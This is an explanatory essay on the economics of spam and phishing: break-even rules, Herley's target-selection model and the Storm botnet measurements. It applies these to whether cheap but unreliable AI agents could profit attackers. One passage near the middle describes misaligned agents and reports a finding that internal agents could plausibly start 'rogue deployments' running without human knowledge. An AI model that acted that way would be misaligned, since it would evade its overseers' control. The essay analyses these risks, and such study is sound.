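# What the economics of spam and phishing shows about unreliable AI agents

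## What is being compared, and which quantities decide it?

Spam is unsolicited bulk email, usually with something to sell. Phishing messages imitate a bank, an employer or another trusted sender to get the reader's password or money. Both make money even though almost every message fails, because each extra message costs the sender nearly nothing. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, also fail often. Whether spam is a good guide to the harm agents could do depends mostly on costs, and security economists worked out much of the theory before such agents existed.

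People who doubt that today's agents are dangerous argue that an agent too unreliable to finish a ten-step office task will also fail at a ten-step crime. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the language model GPT-3, makes an early version of this argument. It describes a hypothetical disinformation bot for social media that writes coherently 99% of the time. A person would still have to filter its output to catch the other 1%, which limits how far the operation can grow.

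The other side replies that spam fails almost always and still spreads. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, gives the arithmetic: if only one person in a million believes an offer of easy money from a Nigerian prince, an online population of two billion still contains 2,000 believers. (The one in a million is his illustration, not a measured rate.)

Few authors have applied this argument to AI agents in print. The two clearest statements are *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) and *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026). Both papers are about criminals who want money. Zhuo and colleagues argue more bluntly that agents need not be expert hackers, because attackers can afford to fail repeatedly when each attempt is cheap. To the objection that criminals may avoid a costly,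 failure-prone tool in work that calls for stealth and discipline, they reply that phishing kits, ready-made packages for running fake login pages, were also unreliable at first but still made money at scale. That is a fair historical point, but it can't settle much without figures for what an agent's attempt costs and brings in, which they don't give.

Carlini and colleagues argue that if 1% or 10% of attempted break-ins fail because the model hallucinated a flaw, the attack loses only 1% or 10% of its value. This is right for revenue, but profit falls faster. If costs are half of revenue, losing a tenth of the revenue removes a fifth of the profit. An attacker who succeeds nine times in ten is also far from the position of a spammer, most of whose attempts fail. Cases like the spammer's are harder to judge, and the formula for them has to include costs.

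### The break-even rule

An attempt is one message or one agent run aimed at one target. The success rate, p, is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. The cost per attempt, c, is the full cost of one more attempt, including computing, labour and any loss from being noticed. The gain, V, is what one success is worth to the attacker before costs.

An attacker who makes N attempts spends Nc and can expect pN successes, worth pNV in all. The attempts pay when pNV exceeds Nc. N cancels, which leaves

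pV > c, or equivalently p > c/V.

The ratio c/V, the cost of an attempt divided by the value of a success, is the break-even success rate, below which repeated attempts lose money. Suppose a stolen account is worth $200 and a message costs one cent. The break-even rate is 0.01/200, or one in 20,000, so an attacker who sends 100,000 messages spends $1,000 and needs five victims to recover it. If the attacker instead spends an hour working on each target by hand, and values that hour at $20, the break-even rate rises to one in ten.

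Herley writes the same condition as E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the gain averaged over all attacks, including failures, and corresponds to pV here. Averaging matters because it's easy to think up an attack that works in a particular case. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name. Knowing it may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

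The rule covers one more attempt and leaves out the set-up cost. Carlini and colleagues include that cost in a toy model, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the means to exploit it. If one recipient in 10,000 falls for the one-cent message, twice the break-even rate, each message makes an average profit of one cent. An attacker who spent $5,000 on set-up then needs 500,000 messages to recover it. Sending more messages can recover the set-up cost only if each message makes a profit on average.

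Herley has a good argument that c is above zero even for automated attacks. If an attack cost nothing, attackers would hit every target continuously, and there would be far more spam than there is. Some of the cost comes after the break-in. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule", who receives the transfer and sends the money on by a route that nobody can reverse. Each mule can be used only once or twice. Failed attacks can also add to the cost, though Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, thinks an individual failure does an attacker little harm unless it alerts defenders and gives away techniques or infrastructure that later campaigns need.

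Another quantity is the checking cost, v, which is the cost of finding out whether an apparent success is real. Spam hardly has this cost. A spammer who sells pills doesn't need to check anything, since the payment either arrives or doesn't. But an agent may report that it has broken into a system when it has not. Suppose that five runs in a hundred report success, only one of the five reports is true, and each takes $20 of somebody's time to check. Checking then adds $1 to the average cost of every run. With V at $200 and p at 1%, the expected gain per run is $2, so checking uses up half of it before anyone pays for computing. Filtering the disinformation bot's output is an older example of the same cost, because somebody has to read all of the output to find the 1% that is nonsense.

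### Attacks that scale and attacks that do not

Herley also sorts money-making attacks by how their total cost, C(N), grows with the number of targets, N. A scalable attack is one whose total cost grows much more slowly than the number of targets. His condition is

C(2N) ≪ 2C(N),

which means that doubling the targets adds little cost. Mass phishing is the standard example. Let the set-up cost $5,000 and each message a hundredth of a cent. Five million messages cost $5,500 and ten million cost $6,000, where a cost in strict proportion would have come to $11,000. (Reaching more people never costs less in total, so C(2N) can't fall below half of 2C(N). "Much smaller" is a loose sign for "close to half".) Herley made the case in a 2010 talk, which Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) reported with the same two volumes: once the infrastructure is in place, the second five million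 messages are a negligible expense. Revenue doubles all the same, and so, in his words, "you attack everyone as often as possible."

A non-scalable attack is one whose cost grows in proportion to the number of targets. Herley's example is spear phishing, in which each message draws on research about one particular person, and researching the thousandth person takes as long as researching the first. According to the abstract of *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, the paper behind the talk, an attacker who spends effort on each user reaches far fewer of them and must make up for it with victims of higher than average value. This makes choosing targets a problem in itself because attackers also incur costs on targets that yield nothing, as Herley (2012) points out in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*

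### Where an agent run fits

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, defines an agentic AI system as one that pursues goals through multiple steps: it interprets instructions, tracks its state, observes its environment, chooses actions and uses the results to decide what to do next. A language model on its own returns text, but an agent can also run code, operate a web browser or call other software, so it has effects in the world.

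The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats unreliable agents as a hazard in their own right because they act where a chatbot would only give a person text to review. That concern is about accidents in legitimate work, where failures cause the harm. When an attacker uses an agent, most of the harm comes from the attempts that succeed, and the failed ones usually do little.

Like a spam message, an agent run can be copied by anyone who has the software, so the same agent with the same instructions can go after one target or a thousand. But Princeton's *RFC AI Agent Security* reports that the same agent, given the same task under identical conditions, frequently produces different outcomes. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* measures this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, and the gap between them is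 substantial.

If an agent succeeds in 30% of tries and the tries are independent, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries and about a 0.2% chance of succeeding in all five. An employer who wants a dependable assistant cares about the chance of succeeding every time, while an attacker may need only one success. A good part of the disagreement seems to come from people judging an attacker's tool by an employer's standard.

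The 83% depends on the tries being independent, and on a single target they often aren't. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, notes that today's mass attacks, such as worms and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), typically all fail or all succeed against a given target, because a defence that stops one copy will usually stop the rest. These failures are correlated because they share a cause, so after one try fails, another is likely to fail too. AI might weaken the correlation by making each attempt different, and Lohn examines what would follow if it did. The correlation matters less to an attacker who spreads attempts over many targets, unless the targets all use the same defence.

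The bigger difference from spam is that somebody pays for computing every time an agent runs. A spammer can write one message and send it ten million times, but an agent works through its task afresh for each target, and longer tasks cost more. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of a personalised phishing message at under one cent, even with the most expensive model setting in its tests. Conversations cost more: in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), speaking agents succeeded in 36% of test scams, at an average of under $0.75 per success. The cost per success is c/p, and an attack is profitable only if V exceeds it. If the $0.75 leaves out the failed calls, the true figure is about two dollars, which is still very little compared with the contents of a bank account. However, these test figures don't include the cost of finding real victims.

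Carlini and colleagues have the most useful comparison, because they gave ordinary software and language models the same job: searching half a million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron for secrets such as passwords. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 to run, while the most cost-efficient language models cost roughly $60 to $100. The language models found over 600 passwords, against slightly more than 300 for the scanning tool, and more than 95% of their hits were correct, against just under 70%. On these numbers, the language model is worth its price once a password is worth more than $0.40, provided that a human can weed out the false hits for free (v = 0).

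Zhuo and colleagues write that agents can probe thousands of targets "at almost no additional cost", which is more than this evidence yet supports. Carlini and colleagues concede that some of their own attacks were still too expensive to scale widely in 2025, and their argument depends on prices continuing to fall.

Strictly, a large agent campaign is not scalable in Herley's sense. If set-up costs $5,000 and each message costs a hundredth of a cent, spending on messages matches the set-up cost only after 50 million messages. If each agent run costs two dollars, spending on runs matches it after 2,500, and beyond that point the total cost grows nearly in proportion to the number of targets. But the campaign is still very different from an attacker spending a $20 hour on each target. At two dollars a run and $200 a success, one success in a hundred is enough to break even. You need c, V and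 p to tell whether an attack is profitable, even if you know it is non-scalable.

The analysis so far assumes that a human criminal runs the agent for profit. It fits a misaligned agent, meaning an AI agent that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, less well. Such an agent may not pursue money, which makes V hard to state, and people who notice a failed attempt may shut the agent down, which could make c very large. Herley considers only attacks for profit, so his results do not automatically carry over. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, examined the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that they could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly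 robust. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

The remaining questions are when repeated attempts are cheap enough for even a very low success rate to be profitable, and when the cost per attempt, including checking and the risk of being noticed, is high enough to decide the outcome.

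## How can spam pay when nearly every message fails?

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, published what they believed to be the first large-scale measurement of how often spam works. Two of the three numbers in the break-even rule could already be estimated. People who send spam for hire quote prices, which gives the cost per attempt, and the online shops that use spam pay commission on each sale, which gives the gain. The success rate was much harder to find because it depends on how hundreds of millions of strangers respond, so people relied on anecdotes and guesses. Joshua Corman of IBM said that spam from one botnet, Storm, was making "millions and millions of dollars every day", and the researchers knew of no public data that could confirm or refute him.

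The researchers could have measured sales from spam directly by opening a shop and advertising it that way, but that would have meant sending spam themselves. Instead, they altered part of the spam that the Storm botnet was already sending.

### Inside the Storm botnet

Storm's owners ran a handful of master servers and used hijacked computers for the other work. "Workers" sent the messages, while "proxies" carried orders from the master servers to the workers and brought back delivery reports. An infected computer automatically became a proxy if outsiders could reach it over the internet. The researchers therefore infected eight simulated computers in their laboratory, waited for them to become proxies, and read the traffic passing through them. During the experiment, 75,869 workers connected to the eight proxies, which the researchers estimated was about 1.5% of the network.

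Each batch of orders held message templates, a list of email addresses and a list of web links to insert. The researchers' software replaced Storm's links with links to their own websites. The workers then sent the spam to the listed addresses as usual, but anyone who clicked landed on a harmless copy of the advertised site.

One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. The researchers' copy of the site looked and worked like the original until the shopper pressed "Checkout", which brought up an error page. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale but never collected card details. Two other campaigns, one timed for April Fool's Day, tried to spread Storm by telling people to download software to view an electronic postcard. The researchers' version of that software sent one signal to their server and quit. The signal showed that a visitor had run the program and that the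 real one would probably have infected the machine.

"Spamalytics" argues that its experiment did not increase harm. The researchers' proxies sent no spam, the worker bots would have switched to other proxies if these eight had not existed, and some recipients received a safe link in place of a dangerous one.

Many of the visitors were crawlers, programs that security companies and rival researchers run to follow the links in spam automatically. Counting them would have inflated the success rate, so each pharmacy link carried an identifier that tied it to a single message. The researchers blacklisted visitors who arrived without an identifier or with several different ones. They also blacklisted machines that loaded pages without images or scripts, and machines that downloaded the postcard program ten times or more. Finally, they slipped into Storm's list some web addresses that no spam message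 ever contained, so anyone who visited those must have been studying the botnet.

Filtering out crawlers made a large difference. Only 10.2% of the internet addresses that visited the pharmacy with a valid identifier belonged to crawlers, but blacklisted machines made 87% of all non-image requests to the site. A few sophisticated crawlers may still have passed as visitors. No crawler completed a purchase, so the filter doesn't affect the count of sales.

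### From 348 million addresses to 28 sales

The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008, the postcard campaign for a week, and the April Fool campaign for three days.

| | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
| Messages accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
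| Visits, without crawlers | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Purchases or infections | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Success rate per address targeted | 1 in 12.4 million | 1 in 265,000 | 1 in 178,000 |

(Kanich and colleagues also give a lower total for the April Fool campaign, 38.7 million, which would make its rate one in 172,000.)

About three-quarters of the pharmacy messages were never delivered, because the address was dead or the receiving mail server refused the sender. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other 82.7 million reached an inbox rather than a junk folder, since every provider filters differently. Roughly one accepted message in 7,900 produced a visit, and one visitor in 376 tried to buy something. Of the 28 people who tried to buy, 27 wanted a male-enhancement product.

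The 348 million messages went to 214 million different addresses, so Storm emailed many people more than once. The rate was one sale per 7.6 million addresses.

The postcard sites asked for no money, and about one visitor in 12 ran the program. (CCIED's *Spamalytics* project page rounds this to one in ten.) Per message, the two campaigns succeeded about 47 and 70 times as often as the pharmacy campaign.

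With only 28 sales, though, chance alone could have produced 20 or 38 from the same campaign. These sales were also only attempts to check out, and the researchers couldn't know whether the card would have worked or whether the shopper would have completed the purchase.

### The accounts

The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, a bit under $100 each. Revenue averaged about $100 a day, or $140 on days when the campaign was active. If the eight proxies saw 1.5% of Storm, the whole botnet was bringing in around $7,000 a day from pharmacy spam, or $9,500 on active days. Kanich and colleagues extrapolate to about $3.5 million a year if the spam had gone out continuously at the active rate. They call this a healthy enterprise, though it is hundreds of times less than Corman's figure.

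That is revenue, and the profit is much harder to estimate. The sales come to $7.86 per million messages. The researchers assumed that the spam sent customers to an affiliate programme, which runs the shop and pays outsiders a commission for bringing in buyers. They also assumed that the two sides split the money about evenly, which leaves the spammer $3.93 per million. The going price for hiring someone to deliver spam was much higher, at a little under $80 per million.

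At $80 per million messages, a spammer who hired Storm for this campaign would have paid about $27,800 to earn $1,366. Delivery would have had to be 20 times cheaper to break even. Each message costs $0.00008 and each sale earns the spammer about $49, so breaking even requires one sale per 610,000 messages. The measured rate was one in 12.4 million. Kanich and colleagues cite an earlier model with a speculative estimate that one response in a million would keep spam profitable, but even that rate would have lost money at these prices.

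But Storm kept sending pharmacy spam, so presumably somebody was making a profit. The researchers think the botnet's owners were sending the spam for themselves and so paid nobody to deliver it. They have some evidence for this. Only the owners had a reason to run the postcard campaigns, and the pharmacy campaign targeted an almost identical mix of email providers. Both kinds of campaign also later targeted addresses that Storm had copied from the hard drives of infected computers. Storm's smaller campaigns, which may have been paid work for outsiders, showed neither pattern.

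If they are right, the main cost of distribution was the labour of writing and maintaining the botnet software, which they estimate at roughly the pay of two or three good programmers. That cost is the same whether the botnet sends a million messages or a billion. The owners of the hijacked computers paid for the electricity and bandwidth, so each extra message cost Storm's owners almost nothing.

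This explanation isn't quite complete. If the owners could have sold the same capacity to other spammers at $80 per million messages, then using it to sell pills, which brought in at most $8 per million, was a bad business decision. It makes sense only if there weren't enough customers at the higher price. Kanich and colleagues conclude something similar, that the market in hired spam was too small or too inefficient to produce competitive prices, and that a profitable campaign needed a team that could do everything itself. They found this encouraging because such thin margins would leave spammers vulnerable to new defences.

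One such defence was an old proposal to charge postage on email. A commentator at CircleID (2008) calculated that a hundredth of a cent per message would hardly trouble ordinary users but would ruin spammers. Storm's figures support this, since the postage would be $100 per million messages, about 13 times the pharmacy's revenue from that many. The commentator then dropped the idea because bots send most spam. The owners of the infected machines would end up paying the postage, and a charge on attempts deters attackers only if they pay it themselves.

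Ranking attacks by success rate alone can give the wrong order. Herley cites a market price of $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines in developed countries, or at most 18 cents each. At 18 cents, the postcard campaign's 316 infections were worth $57, or 68 cents per million messages. The pharmacy campaign succeeded 47 times less often but earned over ten times more per message before the split with the shop. Storm's owners may have valued infected machines above the market price, since they needed a steady supply of them to keep sending.

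Kanich and colleagues call Storm's numbers a single data point and caution strongly against using their rates to justify assumptions in any other context. One reason is that response rates in their data differed widely between countries, with India, Pakistan and Bulgaria at the top and the United States at the bottom. For most countries the ranking was much the same for pills and for postcards, so the researchers suspect that the quality of spam filtering and the experience of users matter more than what the spam offers. A campaign with a different mix of recipients could have had a very different success rate. It is safer to draw conclusions only about orders of magnitude. Spam can continue at a success rate below one in ten million, and at that rate a delivery price of $80 per million messages is far too high.

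### Access is easier to get than money

A pill spammer gets paid when a message succeeds. Most other attacks yield something like a password or an infected computer, which the attacker still has to turn into cash. Herley thinks that step is the harder one. Stealing bank passwords scales well, but the number of money mules a thief can recruit limits the whole business. He thinks this explains reports that stolen credentials sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

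The break-even rule treats V as fixed, but the value of a stolen password depends on how many mules the thief has. If a thief has enough mules for 50 accounts, the fifty-first password is worth almost nothing, however little it cost to steal. An attacker whose software steals ten times as many passwords would need ten times as many mules to earn ten times as much.

Herley finds most other consumer accounts even less rewarding. Criminals who take over a social network account typically write to the victim's friends, claim to be stranded in London and ask for money, which takes a lot of labour. A hijacked computer can send spam, but Herley cites an estimate that a botnet responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million. He also discusses an attack that did a lot of harm but earned nothing. The attackers spent several hours getting into the journalist Matt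 Honan's Twitter and iTunes accounts, then wiped several of his devices. Honan considered himself lucky that they hadn't gone on to his bank, but Herley thinks anyone who tried to make money from that access would have been disappointed.

Some of this is now out of date. Herley listed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, as one possible strategy, which worked best against people without good backups. Criminals have since built a large business on it. Victims send the money themselves, usually in cryptocurrency that no bank can recover, so the shortage of money mules protects them much less.

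Banks turned out to be the scarce resource for spam that sells goods. In the 2011 study *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the Storm group, collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and followed the trade through to delivery. One of their orders shows how many parties a sale could involve. In October 2010 a botnet called Grum sent an advertisement for Viagra. Its link led to a domain from a Russian registrar, with a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page ran on a machine in Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

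The researchers wanted to know which of these parties a spammer would struggle to replace. Domain names cost under a dollar each in bulk. Thousands of companies offered hosting, some of it for as little as $30 a month, and suppliers of pills seemed plentiful. Banks were another matter. The researchers placed more than 100 orders and obtained transaction details for 76 of them, and only 13 banks had handled all 76. Once they weighted the shops by how much spam advertised them, three banks accounted for over 95% of the goods. (The weighting assumes that every shop in an affiliate programme used the same bank as the shops where they had bought something. Their own orders bore this out with two exceptions.)

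Few banks will knowingly process payments that the industry calls high-risk, and opening a merchant account takes days or weeks of checks. Some middlemen lend out their own accounts, but the researchers found none who would provide one in less than five days, and the middlemen hold back some of the money in case of trouble. The shops' dependence on banks probably also explains why they usually delivered the goods. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) noted with some surprise that almost all the settled purchases were delivered. A shop that took the money and sent nothing would face many refund claims through the card network, and could lose its bank.

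Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American credit card issuers refuse certain kinds of payment to a blacklist of banks used by spammers. They doubted that putting pressure on the banks directly would work quickly, and the sales may be legal in the countries where those banks operate. A few test purchases would keep the blacklist up to date, and issuers could add a bank faster than a spammer could find a new one. The researchers expected political difficulties, but pointed out that American issuers had already stopped settling some online gambling payments.

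Virus Bulletin warned against expecting the closure of three banks to end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. The follow-up orders that Levchenko and colleagues placed over the next four months show that spammers could replace a bank, though they seem to have had few to choose from. Many affiliate programmes stayed with the same bank, and most of those that moved went to another of the 13. But three large pharmacy programmes switched at about the same time to an Azerbaijani bank that hadn't appeared in the first round.

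### What spam earns and what it costs everyone else

In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) used the work of researchers who had infiltrated spammers' operations to estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertise gross about $200 million a year worldwide. Herley cites a more detailed study that puts the revenue of spammers alone at tens of millions. The two estimates are roughly consistent, since Levchenko and colleagues give the usual commission as 30% to 50% of a sale, which would leave spammers $60 million to $100 million of the $200 million.

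Extrapolating from Storm's results gives a total in the same range, although Kanich and colleagues warn against this kind of extrapolation. They cite an estimate of 120 billion spam messages a day. If each had earned as much as Storm's pharmacy messages did on average, the total would have been about $340 million a year.

Spam costs everyone else far more than it earns. Rao and Reiley estimate that it costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, which they consider conservative next to the often-cited figure of $50 billion. For every dollar that spam brings in, other people therefore lose about a hundred. The true ratio is probably higher, because the revenue is worldwide and the cost is only American. The article *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million a Year* reports that this ratio is worse than even that of car theft, in which the thief gains a car.

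Small profits for the attacker are weak evidence that an unreliable tool does little harm. A single failed spam message does almost no harm, but recipients have to delete, filter or otherwise deal with billions of them. Profit indicates whether attackers will keep going, which depends more on the cost per attempt.

That cost fell after the Storm study. The same article quotes Rao and Reiley's later figure for the marginal price of spam delivery, $20 to $50 per million messages. Rao and Reiley argue that legal action against payment processing, or even spamming the spammers, could raise costs enough to make many campaigns unprofitable at that price. Even at $20 per million, a hired spammer with Storm's success rate and a $49 commission would have spent five times what the campaign earned. Campaigns that paid for delivery must have sold to more people than Storm did, or made more from each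 customer, perhaps through repeat orders.

Storm's owners could accept one sale in 12.4 million messages because each extra message cost them less than the 0.0004 cents it earned on average. Very few kinds of attempt are cheap enough for such a low success rate to pay. If an attacker sold pills through AI-written personal messages at one cent each, and did no better than Storm, each $98 sale would cost $124,000. On a $49 commission, the attacker would break even only if one recipient in 4,900 bought. If each attempt were an agent run that cost two dollars, about one in 24 would have to buy.

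## Why must attackers who spend effort on each target be selective?

An attacker who can't reduce the cost of each attempt can still succeed more often by choosing whom to attack. This matters most when victims are rare. In Herley's Nigerian prince example, only 2,000 of the two billion people online would believe the story. An almost free email can reach all of them, but an attacker who spent an hour worth $20 on each person online would need $40 billion, or $20 million per believer. Herley's article *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* makes the general point that the difficulty of finding victims depends on how rare they are, not on how many exist.

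His 2012 paper on Nigerian scammers turns this into a model of how an attacker should choose.

### A model of choosing targets

Herley's model has N people, and the density, d, is the share who are viable targets. Attacking a viable target brings a net gain of G, and attacking anyone else loses the cost of the attack, C. The world's richest people are easy to identify, but they aren't viable unless the attacker can get money out of them. By Herley's definition, an attack also fails if a thief steals a bank password but can't move the money irreversibly.

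The attacker can't see directly who is viable, only clues such as where people live, where they work and which accounts they hold. Herley assumes that these clues add up to a single score, x. Viable people tend to score higher than non-viable people, but the two groups' scores overlap. The attacker therefore picks a cut-off and attacks everyone above it. This misses some viable targets and includes some people who take effort to attack but yield nothing, whom Herley calls the attacker's false positives.

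Let tp be the share of viable targets that the attacker pursues and fp the share of non-viable ones. The expected return is

(d·tp·G − (1−d)·fp·C)·N.

An attacker who goes after everyone has tp = 1 and fp = 1, and makes a profit only if

d > C/(G + C).

This is the break-even rule again. G is the gain after subtracting the cost of the attack, so G + C equals V, and the share of viable people must exceed c/V. If 1% of people are viable, the net gain from one of them has to be more than 99 times the cost of an attack. If attacks cost nothing, attacking everyone is profitable as long as anyone is viable, so attackers have no reason to be selective.

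When attacking everyone doesn't pay, the attacker needs to know where to set the cut-off. A strict cut-off catches few viable targets and very few others, and loosening it adds more of both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with fp on the horizontal axis and tp on the vertical. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the attacker pursues nobody, to the top right, where the attacker pursues everybody. If the scores were worthless, the curve would be a straight diagonal, because loosening the cut-off would add equal shares of both groups. With useful scores, the curve climbs steeply at first, because loosening the cut-off adds a larger share of the viable targets than of the others, and then flattens.

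The usual measure of a score's quality is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen viable person above a randomly chosen non-viable one. A 90% classifier does this 90% of the time, and a coin toss is a 50% classifier.

Suppose the attacker loosens the cut-off slightly, which raises tp by a small amount Δtp and fp by Δfp. The extra viable targets bring in d·Δtp·G·N, and the extra false positives cost (1−d)·Δfp·C·N. Loosening is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger than the cost, so the attacker should stop where the slope of the curve, Δtp/Δfp, has fallen to

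((1−d)/d)·(C/G).

At that point, the last person added has a C/(G + C) chance of being viable. The attacker is applying the break-even rule to one person at a time, and ignores everyone with a lower chance. Many viable targets escape because the attacker can't see anything that distinguishes them from other people.

To get numbers out of the model, Herley assumes that the scores of non-viable people follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of viable people follow the same curve shifted up by μ. The slope at any score is then e^(μx − μ²/2), and solving for x gives the best cut-off:

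x = μ/2 + ln(slope)/μ.

A 90% classifier needs μ = 1.81 (Herley's paper has 1.18, evidently with two digits swapped). The 95% and 99% classifiers in his examples need about 2.33 and 3.29.

### What happens when viable targets become rarer

Herley's main example sets G at nine times C. That fits an attacker who spends an hour worth $20 on each target to win $200, for a net gain of $180. The results below are for two densities, with 100,000 people and a 90% classifier.

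| | 1 in 10 viable | 1 in 100 viable |
|---|---|---|
| Viable targets | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Slope at the best cut-off | 1 | 11 |
| Best cut-off score | 0.91 | 2.23 |
| Viable targets pursued | 8,180 (81.8%) | 340 (34%) |
| Non-viable targets pursued | 16,380 (18.2%) | about 1,290 (1.3%) |
| Profit | $1.14 million | about $35,000 |
| Profit from attacking everyone | $0 | −$1.8 million |

When the density of viable people falls tenfold, the number of victims falls 24-fold. A factor of ten comes from there being fewer viable people. The rest comes from the stricter cut-off, which makes the attacker give up on two-thirds of the viable people who remain. Profit falls 32-fold, although the cost, the gain and the quality of the scores are unchanged.

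The model also limits the share of viable targets that a selective attacker will pursue. If attacking everyone is unprofitable, the slope at the best cut-off must be above 1, so an attacker with a 90% classifier pursues at most 81.8% of viable targets. If even the most promising 1% of the population would be unprofitable as a group, the slope must be about 100, and the same attacker pursues about 5%.

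The number of victims falls faster and faster as density drops. Herley's figures give these results per million people, with a better classifier (95%) and a net gain of 20 times the cost:

| Viable people per million | Share of them pursued | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 68.3% | 6,830 |
| 1,000 | 30.1% | 301 |
| 100 | 6.5% | 6 or 7 |
| 10 | 0.61% | 0.06 |

The paper's best-known claim is that a tenfold fall in density can cut the number of victims a thousandfold. This is correct for a 90% classifier and a net gain of 100 times the cost, when the density drops from one in 100,000 to one in a million. But in a population of 200 million, that is a fall from about four victims to practically none. (One passage of the paper mistakenly gives 80 victims instead of four, a figure that fits the 95% classifier.) The attack was hardly worth running even before the fall, so the 24-fold drop is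 more informative, because it happens to an attack that was making money.

The size of these drops also depends heavily on the bell curves. At one viable person in a million, the cut-off is six standard deviations above the average non-viable person, and nobody has data on what clues about victims look like that far out. But for any ROC curve, a tenfold fall in density raises the required slope at least tenfold, so the attacker pursues a smaller share of a smaller group.

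Some clues identify viable targets much better than a bell curve allows. A server that reports an outdated software version may be vulnerable, and an attacker can scan for such servers with little effort, even if they are rare. The model applies best where viability is hidden, as gullibility is, or depends on several conditions at once. In Herley's example, the victim must have money, run a particular piece of vulnerable software, bank on the affected machine and hold an account from which money can be transferred irreversibly.

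Many small weaknesses are therefore worth less to an attacker than one large one. Herley takes the case above, in which the attacker pursues 34% of viable people, and divides those people among 20 unrelated weaknesses. Each weakness now has a twentieth of the density, the slope rises from 11 to 220, and the attacker pursues only about 2% of viable people. That is 17 times fewer victims, though just as many people are vulnerable. With enough different weaknesses, almost nobody would be worth attacking even if everyone were vulnerable to something. This assumes that trying each weakness takes separate effort. A tool that could check a target for all 20 with the effort of checking for one would restore the original density.

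### Good selection needs victims to learn from

A better classifier would solve most of the attacker's problem. At a slope of 1,000, a 99% classifier still finds 32% of viable targets, while a 90% classifier finds 0.19%. Herley doubts that attackers can build such a good classifier, because it needs many examples of both viable and non-viable people. Non-viable people are easy to find, but when only one person in 100,000 is viable, the attacker has hardly any victims to learn from and can't find more without the classifier. Herley calls this a Catch-22. Where victims are common enough to supply the examples, the attacker has much less need of a good classifier. Criminals who compete for the same victims also have little reason to pool their data, as legitimate researchers can.

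*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* illustrates how hard it is to pick out viable targets by comparing the attacker with doctors, who have decades of research and millions of cases to draw on. Mammograms catch about 94% of cancers and raise a false alarm in 6.5% of healthy women, so a positive result is about 14 times as common among women with cancer as among healthy women. For decisions to remove an appendix, the ratio is about 8. An attacker who needs one success in 20 attempts, in a population where one person in 10,000 is viable, needs clues that are about 500 times as common among viable people as among the rest. Clues as accurate as a mammogram would be enough only if at least one person in about 280 were viable.

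A clue that works well in one population can also be nearly useless in another. If a certain sign gives a 90% chance of success where one person in 100 is viable, the same sign gives a chance of under 1% where one in 100,000 is. (The article says 0.09%. Bayes's theorem without the article's approximation gives 0.9%.)

There are ways around the Catch-22. Herley notes that people who have already fallen for a Nigerian scam may be more likely to fall for a follow-up in which somebody offers to recover the lost money. A list of past victims has a high density of viable targets, so an attacker who has one doesn't need a classifier.

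Attackers who misjudge their situation can earn far less than they expect, or even lose money. Herley imagines one who believes that the classifier is 99% accurate, the net gain is 100 times the cost and one person in 1,000 is viable, when the true figures are 90%, 20 times and one in 10,000. He calculates that this attacker's successes bring in 6,883 times less than expected, even assuming that the attacker still picks the right cut-off. An attacker who acted on the mistaken beliefs would set it far too low. At $20 per attack, the expected profit of about $1.5 million per million people would become a loss of about $180,000.

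### Attackers can run out of money first

Herley argues that attackers can go broke before a rare success arrives, even if their attacks are profitable on average. If a victim is worth 1,000 times the cost of an attack, the cut-off for choosing targets that maximizes average profit is quite loose, even when few targets are viable. An attacker who uses that cut-off may still run out of money before finding a victim.

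In Herley's example, each attack costs $20, each victim yields $20,000 and one attack in 1,000 succeeds. An attacker with $10,000 can afford 500 attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is 0.999^500, or 61%. (The paper gives 60.1%, a small error.) Even after 1,000 attempts and $20,000, the chance of having found no victim is 37%. The attacker can't tell bad luck from a bad plan, because the gain, the density of victims and the quality of the scores can be learned only by trying, and the money may run out first.

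He overstates this somewhat, because one in 1,000 is the success rate for the least promising people above the cut-off, and the average is better. With his density of one in 10,000 and a 90% classifier, about one attack in 410 succeeds. The chance of 500 straight failures then falls to 30%, which is still a serious risk for anyone on a fixed budget.

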